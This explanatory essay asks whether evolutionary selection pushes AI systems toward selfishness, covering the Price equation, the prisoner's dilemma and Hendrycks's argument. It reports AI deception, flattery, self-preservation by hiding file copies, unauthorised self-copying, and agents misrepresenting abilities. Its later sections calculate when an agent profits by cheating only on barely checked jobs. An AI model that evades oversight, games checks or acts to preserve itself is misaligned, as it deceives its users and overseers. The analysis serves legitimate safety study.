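# Does competition make AI systems selfish or cooperative?

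## How selection can act on AI systems

AI systems compete in several ways. Developers choose which experimental model to release, companies choose which assistant to buy, programmers choose which freely available model to build on, and investors choose which laboratory to fund. A system that wins these contests leaves more copies, imitations and successors than one that loses. According to one argument, this selection will favour deception and the hoarding of resources, as natural selection often has among animals. Critics reply that selection has also produced tame animals and mutual aid between species, and that people still decide which AI systems to copy.

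Both sides use terms from evolutionary theory, adapted to AI. Selection happens when a trait becomes more common because systems with it leave more copies, or stay in use longer, than systems without it. A system's fitness is the rate at which people or programs copy it, imitate its design or keep it in use, and is not a measure of quality or moral worth. A lineage is a line of AI systems that descend from one another by copying, retraining, imitation or inherited instructions. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which systems get copied, such as a developer, a customer, a regulator or an unsupervised market.

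Much of the debate concerns language-model agents. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). What it has learned is stored in a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. On its own the model only produces text. An agent is the model plus a program around it. The program supplies standing instructions (the system prompt) and tools such as a web browser or a command line. When the model outputs a command, the program carries it out and feeds the result back as new text, and this loop continues until the task ends. Two agents with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently if their prompts or tools differ. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an agent with access to its own files could also copy its weights and start a second instance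 of itself.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation); those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness); and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Because the principles don't mention genes, Dan Hendrycks could apply them to AI in 2023, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, can grant that AI development meets this minimal definition while denying that selfishness follows.

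*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that met all three conditions with a simple setup. Twenty agents worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tool for submitting answers, and only their system prompts differed. In one version of the market, agents lost money for each wrong answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a newcomer replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The rewording supplied variation, the copying supplied heredity, and bankruptcy supplied differential fitness. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so the improvement can't have come from any agent trying to stay in business.

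Outside the laboratory, heredity is the easiest condition to document. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and adapt one another's. Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower body of material. Models from the same family shared more traits than models from different families.

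Variation is more contested. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation, because most models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate it. Hintze agrees in the case of a model that spreads only by copying its own weight file, which replicates without evolving because each copy is perfect. But this objection applies only to a model left to itself. When people fine-tune, re-prompt and retrain models, they supply variation from outside, and Lewontin's conditions don't require it to come from within.

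Hintze also built replicators that do vary by themselves. A tiny language model, with about 1.2 million parameters, outputs a 1,791-byte program that trains its own offspring, and the model's occasional copying errors serve as mutations. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. Hintze then padded the program with comments, which the computer copies but never executes. One error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, which makes it a heritable mutation in the full biological sense. This route is still impractical for a realistic model. Hintze estimates that teaching a child model from its parent's output takes billions of tokens and days of computing, and the child acquires only part of the parent's knowledge.

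### What gets copied, and who selects it

Biologists distinguish the thing that passes on its structure, called the replicator, from the thing that succeeds or fails in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the second the interactor. In a market for AI agents, the interactor is usually the running agent, because that is what a customer sees. The replicator can be any of several things.

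| What passes on | How descendants come to differ | Typical selector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning; none in an exact copy | Developers choosing a model to run or build on |
| System prompt | A person or another model rewrites it | The agent's operator, or its earnings |
| Agent template (tools, memory, surrounding code) | Engineers, or the agent itself, edit the code | Whoever sets the benchmark, and adopters |
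| Training recipe (data, architecture, rewards) | Researchers change a part; rivals imitate it | Laboratory managers |
| Product line | A new version succeeds the old | Customers, investors, regulators |

One of these units can be kept while another is discarded. A company might retire a model's weights but use its training recipe for the successor, and a prompt that worked well on one model may be reused on another. The template row also has working examples. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

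Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues that the proper units of selection are whole trained models and their lineages. On this view, a single training run is development, comparable to the growth of an embryo, and selection begins only when people keep, fine-tune, imitate or abandon the finished model. The mathematics assumes, among other things, a stable environment and parents chosen in proportion to their performance. Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible in controlled populations of small models than in commercial markets. Boudry and Friederich argue that because companies borrow ideas from one another freely, a good trait can spread between lineages, and the more this happens, the less sense it makes to speak of one lineage outcompeting another.

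People currently do most of the selecting. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this formally by defining fitness as the computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. Programs propose their successors, and people decide which of them to run. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, observes the same of current methods for evolving prompts and models, where humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction. People may not keep this control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, use Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN, in its summary of that work, expects that agentic AI may soon meet every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution.

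### The Price equation

Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not settle which trait will spread, because copying can alter a trait as well as multiply it. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, keeps the two effects apart:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

Here z is the amount of some trait in a system, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. If a system either has the trait or lacks it, z is 1 or 0 and z̄ is the share of systems that have it. The fitness w is the number of descendants a system leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.

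The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, measures whether systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. The covariance, Cov, is positive when z and w tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when they are unrelated. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, measures how descendants differ from their own parents. Δz is that difference for one parent, and E averages over all parents, with w giving more weight to those with many descendants. If every copy is faithful, Δz is zero and only the selection term remains.

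Suppose a hundred AI agents write software. Half finish sooner by cutting corners, such as skipping tests, and the other half are careful. Customers like speed, so each corner-cutter leaves 1.2 copies on average and each careful agent leaves 1.0. But before the copies go to work, the developer retrains them, which makes a fifth of the corner-cutters' copies careful.

| Stage | Corner-cutters | Careful agents | Corner-cutters' share |
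|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After copying | 60 | 50 | 54.5% |
| After retraining | 48 | 62 | 43.6% |

In the equation's terms, average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05, so selection contributes 0.05/1.1, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Half the parents are corner-cutters with fitness 1.2, and their descendants lose on average a fifth of the trait, so transmission contributes −(0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2)/1.1, a loss of 10.9 points. The trait's share therefore falls by 6.4 points, even though corner-cutters were fitter throughout. Retraining five of the sixty copies would have cancelled the gain from selection in that round. If the developer keeps retraining one in five corner-cutting copies each round, the trait's share falls towards zero, because each corner-cutter leaves only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 corner-cutting descendants while each careful agent leaves one careful descendant.

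The arithmetic is indifferent to direction. Retraining that nudged careful agents towards cutting corners could spread the habit even among customers who punished it.

Real populations show signs of biased copying. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version of their experiment, in which they removed two agents at random each round and reworded the prompts of randomly chosen parents. Accuracy still drifted from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but if the drift is real, rewording alone would account for about half of the rise in the market that fined errors. In a different market, which charged agents for every token they produced, accuracy fell to 10%, so selection evidently overcame any bias from the rewording. On Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles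 the parent. This would be expected if fine-tuners push their copies in similar directions, and it suggests a large transmission term.

Selection can only multiply types that already exist, so in Lo and Zhao's theoretical model, a population may need arbitrarily long to adapt when the best-adapted type starts out rare. In the model, that limit disappears when individuals learn and pass on what they have learned (Lamarckian inheritance). But when agents search for improvements using a badly chosen measure of success, more search leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

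The Price equation can also be applied within a single training run. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat a model's possible answers as the population and training as reproduction, since it makes well-rewarded answers more probable. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. They then measured how strongly a wrong hint could shift the model's answers towards it. The Price equation closely tracked the change in this tendency, even though the reward did not depend on agreement with the user. A trait that changes because it is tied to another trait under selection is called a correlated trait, or, in their term, a hitchhiker.

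This account is compatible with Dalla Riva's, in which training isn't selection at all, because the two describe different populations. If the population consists of answers, training redistributes them much as selection would. If it consists of whole models, training is one of the things that make a descendant differ from its parent, so its effect belongs in the transmission term. The equation accounts for change in whichever population one chooses to count, but it can't forecast the next generation unless one already knows which members will leave descendants and how copying will change them.

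### The prisoner's dilemma and replicator dynamics

In the software example, each type had a fixed fitness. But an agent's success often depends on what other agents do. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the resulting conflict. Suppose two agents working for different firms agree to exchange market data. Each can send accurate data, which takes effort (cooperate), or send junk and still use the data it receives (defect). The table below shows the payoffs, with the row agent's first.

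| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators would earn 3 each. A social dilemma is any situation with this structure, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

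To see what happens in a whole population, one needs a rule that turns payoffs into numbers of descendants. The usual choice is replicator dynamics:

**dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)**

The share of the population that follows strategy i is xᵢ, the strategy's average payoff is fᵢ, and the average payoff across the whole population is f̄. A strategy that earns more than average becomes more common, at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the average. Harris uses a version with discrete generations, where a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by fᵢ/f̄. Both versions assume that strategies are copied faithfully, so the transmission term of the Price equation is zero.

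Now suppose agents meet at random, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 1 + 4x, so defectors always earn 1 + x more. If 90% of agents cooperate, cooperators earn 2.7 and defectors earn 4.6, and one generation of Harris's rule cuts the cooperators' share to 84%. That share keeps falling towards zero, and the average payoff falls from near 3 towards 1.

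That decline runs against the common intuition, supported by Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, that selection improves a population. Harris derives a version of the theorem from the Price equation: without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. The derivation assumes that each type's fitness stays fixed, but in the prisoner's dilemma every new defector lowers everyone else's fitness.

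This result depends largely on random meeting. If cooperators dealt almost entirely with one another, and defectors with other defectors, cooperators would earn close to 3 each and defectors close to 1. Cooperation would then spread under the same equation.

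## What "selfish" and "cooperative" mean for an AI system

In everyday speech, a selfish person cares too little about others. Evolutionary biologists apply the word to behaviour, which they judge by its effects. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick means no harm, but it gets all the food and the host loses its brood, so biologists call the behaviour selfish.

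The usual classification, which goes back to W. D. Hamilton's work in the 1960s, sorts behaviour into four types by how it affects the fitness of the individual that performs it and the fitness of another individual. The four types are shown here with AI agents as examples.

| | Other party gains | Other party loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's fitness rises** | Mutual benefit: a tutoring agent teaches well, and schools renew it | Selfishness: a shopping agent steers buyers to poor products for a commission, which pays for more copies |
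| **The agent's fitness falls** | Altruism: an assistant sends a customer to a better rival and loses the account | Spite: an agent spends its whole budget on fake orders that ruin a competitor, and its operator shuts it down |

Biologists count these effects over a lifetime, which can change how an act is classified. If the grateful customer later brings the assistant three new accounts, the referral was mutual benefit, not altruism. If the ruined competitor's customers move to the saboteur's lineage, the sabotage was selfish, not spiteful. The comparison is always with a similar system that lacks the trait. A mediocre tutor may be better than none, but it still harms its pupils if it keeps out a good one.

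Biologists can measure an act's effects on both organisms by counting offspring, and fitness works equally well when both parties are AI systems. It doesn't work for people, because a user who loses money, time or accurate information has not lost offspring. For people, "gains" and "loses" must therefore refer to their interests. Someone then has to judge what is good for a user, a difficulty biologists mostly avoid.

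To count as cooperative, a trait must benefit another party and spread at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants don't produce dung because it helps beetles, so biologists don't count it as cooperation. Accuracy qualified in the simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers. Correct answers benefited whoever paid for them, and accurate agents left more descendants because of the fines.

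### Motives, power and obedience

The same researchers' other market, which charged for tokens but did not penalise errors, shows how a selfish effect can arise without any agent pursuing its own interest. Average use fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy fell sharply. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Agents that skipped their working stayed solvent and left descendants, and they still collected the full fee for answers that were mostly wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues note that this resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes.

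Strictly, the selfish trait here was answering without writing out the working, and inaccuracy was correlated with it. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. A model that could do these sums without writing anything down might have produced short, correct answers in the same market, which would have benefited everyone.

An agent can also have a selfish motive without benefiting from it. It might try to preserve itself by hiding a copy of its files, but its developers might find the copy, delete it and train the successor differently. The agent would then have poor fitness despite its selfish aim. An assistant that really cared about its users, and sold well because of it, would be altruistic in the everyday sense, but a biologist would classify its behaviour as mutual benefit.

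Power-seeking is a separate concept, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence*. They review the argument that advanced AI systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power dangerously in pursuit of their other goals. It rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this idea: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The argument doesn't require a population or any copying, so it could apply to the only AI system in the world.

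But it does require goals. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes a similar point in *The Resource Frame* (2026), first titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He writes that the argument holds only for systems that act on final goals, not for systems that merely reason about them.

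Selection requires copying but not goals, the opposite of power-seeking. Evidence for one route to dangerous AI is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. An agent that seizes a company's servers to finish a calculation is seeking power, but the tendency to do this is a selfish trait only if it leads to the agent being copied more or used longer, which won't happen if the company scraps the agent.

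An agent is obedient if it follows instructions, whoever benefits. If its owner orders it to file false insurance claims, filing them is obedient and refusing is disobedient, even though refusing spares the insurer a loss. Developers have good reason to select for obedience, but obedience alone doesn't make a system cooperative towards anyone except the people who give it orders.

### Towards whom?

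Calling a trait selfish or cooperative is incomplete without saying toward whom. An agent may deal with its owner, users, other AI systems, copies of itself and outsiders, and the same habit can help some of them and harm others.

The line between self and other depends on what one counts. Suppose an agent hands its remaining computing budget to another copy of itself and shuts down. This is altruism if one counts running agents, but if one counts weights, nothing has been sacrificed, because the same weights are still in use. *Non-Competitive Superintelligence* raises the possibility that a self-interested system need not be selfish if its sense of self extends beyond its own hardware, software and directives. Such a self-image could change how the system behaves, but it would not change which structures pass from one generation to the next, and selection acts on those structures.

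Four cases test these definitions.

Suppose users keep an assistant because it flatters them. Their enjoyment of the praise is a real benefit, and it helps the trait spread. But if the praise persuades someone to put their savings into a bad business plan, that user is worse off than with a candid assistant. A sensible rule is to count the user's gains and losses over the whole relationship, as biologists do with lifetime fitness. Under this rule, flattery that does more harm than good is selfish towards users, even though they chose it, while flattery that merely cheers them up is not. Drexler considers this kind of harm the primary concern. In his view, selection by people favours systems that are very good at giving them what they appear to want, possibly at the cost of their judgement and agency.

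**An agent that cheats third parties for its owner.** An agent that lies to suppliers to get lower prices is cooperative towards its owner and selfish towards the suppliers. It may be fully obedient and have no aims of its own. If other firms notice the savings and adopt the same agent, the lying becomes more common, whatever anyone's motives were. If the suppliers can only complain, their losses don't affect the agent's fitness, meaning how often firms copy it. But lying may become unprofitable if they can refuse to deal with the agent or sue its owner.

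Two selling agents that keep prices high together are cooperating in the full technical sense, because they face a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting the other is defection. The payoff table leaves out the buyers, who pay for the sellers' extra earnings. Buyers lose more than the sellers gain, because some who would have bought at the lower price now go without. The agents' behaviour is cooperative towards each other but selfish towards their customers, so an experiment in which AI agents learn to cooperate is good news only if their cooperation harms nobody outside the game.

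Suppose a developer announces that it will retire an old model, then relents because attached users protest. The trait that made users attached has raised the model's fitness. That trait is cooperative towards users if the model serves them well. It may still be selfish towards the developer, which has to keep paying for an outdated system, or towards outsiders if the replacement would have been safer. This can happen without the model trying to survive. If the model had urged users to protest, the immediate effect on its fitness could have been the same, but we would expect it to behave differently later. A model that works to stay in use might try something else once users stopped caring about it, when their attachment would no longer protect it.

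### Does "selfish" explain anything when people do the selecting?

People decide which system to keep in most of these examples, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that the language of selfishness is informative there. They accept that the term "selfish replicators" technically covers traits that breeders choose, but they consider this sense innocuous because it doesn't imply that the individual animals, or AI systems, are selfish or seek dominance. Boudry gives the example of poodles, which people breed for their fluffy coats. The breeders' taste already explains the coat, so it is redundant and misleading to say that poodle genes manipulate our fondness for cute things.

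The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more open to the idea that humans and the things they breed influence each other. Boudry quotes them asking who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more psychoactive THC. They also warn that even if developers select for docility, the platforms that later run a model may select for engagement, virality or skill at evading filters, which could bring selfish traits back. Boudry replies that human purposes explain these traits too. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution.

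The poodle comparison works because breeders can see the coat and want it. With cigarettes, the smoker may not want the addiction, but the manufacturer does. The market that charged for tokens fits neither pattern, because none of its rules rewarded wrong answers. The researchers chose the task because they knew that models tend to be less accurate when they skip their working, but a real customer who sets a token budget might not know this. The customer's purpose would explain the budget but not the errors. Predicting the errors requires knowing whether they put the agent at a disadvantage, which classifying behavior by its effects shows. "Fit, and bad for customers" would do as well as "selfish" here, and Boudry and Friederich are right that selfishness in this sense doesn't imply a drive for dominance.

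### Who benefits when a language model deceives?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry extends the objection to deception. In biology, deception means sending false information that benefits the sender's own survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes become more common when the markings work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gets no comparable benefit, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. On his account, its apparent deceptions imitate human behaviour, much as its declarations of love do.

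Boudry draws on Drexler's general argument that every mental capacity in animals exists because it supported survival and reproduction, since an organism that fails to maintain itself doesn't pass on its genes. AI developers select for different things: parameter settings that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. They don't select for the persistence of individual systems. Many products are also temporary assemblies of several models, with no lasting individual to preserve. Drexler accepts that models can behave as if they wanted to survive, because they learn from the writing of people who do, but he thinks these learned patterns depend more on context and are easier to modify than an evolved drive.

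Drexler adds that the burden of proof is uneven. Pessimists must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerously autonomous, while one workable design that stays under control is enough to refute them. The logic is sound, but competing firms may not copy a safe design even if one exists. Drexler himself lists profit maximisation by companies among the ways self-preserving behaviour could still arise.

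The argument that deception has no beneficiary also has a gap. The running model may not benefit, but a prompt or a set of weights can, in the same sense as a moth's gene. Suppose a firm tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose agent reports the most finished tasks. A prompt that leads its agent to overstate its success has an advantage, and the firm will reuse it, which creates the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing.

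Whether such loops matter in practice is an empirical question. Boudry's standard is demanding. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and improve fitness in the actual environment. Boudry thinks the pressure currently favors honesty, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. However, laboratories can only respond to deception they detect. An experiment by Ying and colleagues, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, meets part of the standard. Agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work by doing so. But each agent rewrote its own instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that deception spreads through a population by copying.

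Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that deception, whether it evolved or emerged from training, gives an AI system leverage over people, especially if the system can also act as an agent. That leverage could help the system acquire further capabilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and uncontrolled evolution could then begin. The authors cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but acknowledge that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution.

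Their reply mostly doesn't address Boudry's account of the origin of deception, because it concerns what deception might lead to. The selection term of the Price equation doesn't depend on a trait's origin either. A model that learned to lie by imitating characters in novels would have a selfish trait once its lies led to more copies of it at other people's expense.

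## The argument that competition breeds selfish AI

People have worried about the evolution of machines since at least 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* to a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier. Butler treated machines as living things that descended from one another, as the pocket watch did from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, machines evolved through their usefulness to people, much as plants and animals evolve through natural selection, and he thought this process was steadily producing humanity's successors.

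He expected these successors to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need someone to build, feed and repair them. But he saw that this dependence might end, since people would gladly build machines that could one day reproduce without help. He closed the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made a similar forecast in *Artificial Life* (1990). An artificial organism that understood its own design could give its offspring whatever improvements it wanted, unlike a giraffe, which can't pass on a neck it has stretched. Artificial organisms would therefore evolve extremely fast. Farmer and Belin expected people to control the designs at first, for commercial purposes, and the organisms to control them later. Economic and political pressure would push the organisms to human levels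 of ability and beyond, perhaps into competition with people. The outcome could be a disaster or humanity's finest creation, depending partly on the drives that the first designers built in.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that good initial design would be enough. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined human minds copied onto computers and competing for work. Minds that hired specialist software for arithmetic, language and finally decision-making would undercut those that did everything themselves, until a rich and busy economy contained nobody who was conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work. Bostrom didn't predict either outcome, but he argued that if competition does favour such agents, no single country could prevent it, because a country that protected less productive ways of living would fall behind its rivals. Only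 a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could.

### Hendrycks's premises

Dan Hendrycks, of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, applied this reasoning to commercial and military AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). More recent warnings that AI could evolve out of control include those of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry and, as Pilgrim and colleagues note, Ramsey and Tao (2026). Hendrycks's case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

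1. AI systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread, so selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries makes this selection strong enough to override what designers intend.
3. Agents under weaker constraints have more options, so they outperform agents under stronger ones.
4. The mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature will not extend from AI systems to people.
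5. Therefore, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Few critics dispute that selection acts on AI systems in some minimal sense. Hendrycks concludes that the only open question is how strong it is. In his view, anyone who thinks selection is negligible has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that their makers won't compete hard.

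He accepts that evolution has produced much cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. But he argues that the usual causes of cooperation wouldn't protect people from AI. AI systems would reciprocate only while people had something to offer them, kinship would lead AI systems to favour one another, and a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

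He also doubts that more intelligent systems will become kind through reasoning. This would protect people only if moral truths exist, reasoning can discover them, they favour human interests, and systems that know them act on them. A system trying to maximise total pleasure, for example, might replace people with machines that use less space and energy.

These points mostly concern a future in which AI systems no longer need people. Hendrycks grants that reciprocity might work with systems about as capable as humans, so the premise about cooperation is weaker for the present than for the far future.

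How alarming the conclusion is depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, so an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed counts as selfish, even if it has no idea what a person is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, likewise counts traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. The power loom would also be selfish by this standard, since it put weavers out of work, and it is easy to agree that competition will produce AI that is selfish in this sense. But Hendrycks also writes that the most influential systems will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", a claim about motives that doesn't follow from the effects. An agent that puts accountants out of work may still obey every instruction it receives. For AI systems to act against the wishes of the people who run them,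 competition has to override designers' intentions or reward agents for evading their constraints.

### Is competition strong enough to override designers?

Hendrycks argues that competition limits designers' freedom to refuse to build selfish systems. If a less scrupulous agent earns more, customers will buy it, and developers of scrupulous agents must build similar agents or lose business. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich instead compare AI development to the domestication of animals.

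His starkest example is a war. Suppose a government believes that giving its autonomous weapons more freedom carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that it will certainly lose the war if it holds back and the enemy doesn't. It may well take the risk, even though neither side wants to lose control of its weapons.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which made its decisions much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. At each step, developers gave up some transparency and control for better performance.

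This history does suggest that developers will sacrifice a safety property that reduces performance. It is weaker evidence that they will accept selfish systems, since an opaque chess program harms nobody. One of Hendrycks's own examples also partly counts against his argument. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, but they had to work around its developers' attempts to make it refuse, so competition hadn't stopped the developers from adding a safeguard.

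How strong selection must be to spread a trait depends on how well developers correct that trait. The corner-cutting software agents described earlier leave 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that a careful agent leaves. If the developer retrains a fraction r of the corner-cutting copies in each generation, a corner-cutter leaves 1.2 × (1 − r) corner-cutting descendants. The habit dies out when that number falls below 1, which happens when r exceeds one-sixth, or about 17%. The developer would have to correct more than half the copies to eliminate a trait that doubled its bearer's copies, but only 5% to eliminate one with a 5% advantage.

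Hendrycks stresses that generations of AI systems could pass in minutes, while human generations take decades. Speed alone doesn't favour selfishness, because a developer who checks every copy also makes more corrections when copying speeds up. But if the developer checks only once every ten generations, a 20% advantage per generation compounds to a factor of 6.2 between checks, and the developer would have to correct 84% of the corner-cutters to keep the habit from spreading. Competition is therefore most likely to override designers when systems are copied faster than developers check them.

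Retraining also works only if developers can still reach the systems. Hendrycks argues that this is often impossible after release because people come to depend on the systems, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and build a more secure one. Bostrom considered preventing harmful variants, perhaps by encrypting a system's design so that any random change would destroy it. He concluded that this wouldn't be enough, since systems can still change in unexpected ways as they learn or combine parts from one another.

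Even very strong selection need not favour harmful traits. In the arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues set up, the threat of bankruptcy made agents accurate when errors cost them money and inaccurate when they paid only for tokens. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends this point to AI in general, arguing that people select AI systems for usefulness, which should make the systems submissive or sycophantic rather than dominant.

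Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection. He lists usefulness among the traits likely to spread, but says that merely appearing useful can spread too, citing flattery as an example. Flattery can harm the user it pleases, so the two accounts disagree less about whether harmful traits will spread than about whether a drive for power will be one of them.

Governments can also change what competition rewards. Aircraft makers and airlines compete for customers, yet Hendrycks reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. He credits a regulator that must approve new aircraft before they enter service, and he wants similar rules for AI. His example supports regulation, but it also counts against the premise that competition overrides good intentions, because companies have much less reason to compromise on safety when unsafe products can't reach the market.

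### Do weaker constraints win?

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their agents open-ended goals with limits such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies loosen this to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser limit can do everything a law-abiding one can, and it can also break the law on the rare occasions when that helps it reach its goals. It should therefore never do worse, and it will sometimes do better.

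This reasoning is sound if the agent chooses well and nobody else reacts to its range of options, but in a market, other people do react. A bank might give an agent access to customers' accounts only if the software prevents it from moving money without approval. An agent that could steal would have more options once it had access, but the bank wouldn't grant it. An agent with visible constraints can therefore be trusted with work that a freer agent can't get.

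A constraint against cheating can raise an agent's earnings even if nobody sees the constraint, because it stops the agent from cheating when the risk is too high. Suppose an agent can pad a bill to gain 3. If the client finds out, the agent keeps the 3 but loses future work worth 20. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating changes the agent's expected earnings by 3 − 20p, so it is profitable only when p is below 15%. At a 30% risk, the agent loses 3 on average each time it cheats.

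Hendrycks's best reply is that capable agents won't be careless. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have long punished aggression and deceit without getting rid of either. Predatory people behave well when they are likely to be caught, so their inclinations survive. Volkswagen similarly deceived emissions inspectors with software that changed how the engine ran during a test, so its cars polluted less than they did on the road.

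To see how much such selectivity helps, suppose clients check 80% of jobs closely, with a 30% chance of catching a padded bill, and barely check the other 20%, with a 2% chance.

| Agent | Earnings on a closely checked job | Earnings on a barely checked job | Average per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Always cheats | 7 | 12.6 | 8.12 |
| Cheats only on barely checked jobs | 10 | 12.6 | 10.52 |

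The selective cheater earns 5.2% more than the honest agent. If agents are copied in proportion to their earnings, selective cheaters competing with honest agents would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 91 generations. That might take decades for commercial models with several releases a year, but only four days for prompts that a program rewrites every hour. Harris shows more generally that if deceiving evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what its real capability contributes, selection favours both capability and deception.

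But the selective cheater has to know which jobs are safe to cheat on. If it mistakes more than about 22% of the closely checked jobs for barely checked ones, it earns less than the honest agent. Clients can exploit this by making their checks unpredictable. When the agent can't tell jobs apart, it faces an average risk of 24.4% each time it cheats, so cheating is never profitable, even though the clients do no more checking.

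Clients also have a reason to pay for honesty. The selective cheater costs them an extra 0.6 per job on average but gains only 0.52, because it occasionally gets caught. If clients instead paid an extra 0.55 to an agent that provably can't pad bills, they would save money and the agent would earn more than the cheater. The margin is only 0.08 per job, so this wouldn't work if the proof cost more than that. Clients also have no such reason to pay for honesty if the agent cheats outsiders on their behalf.

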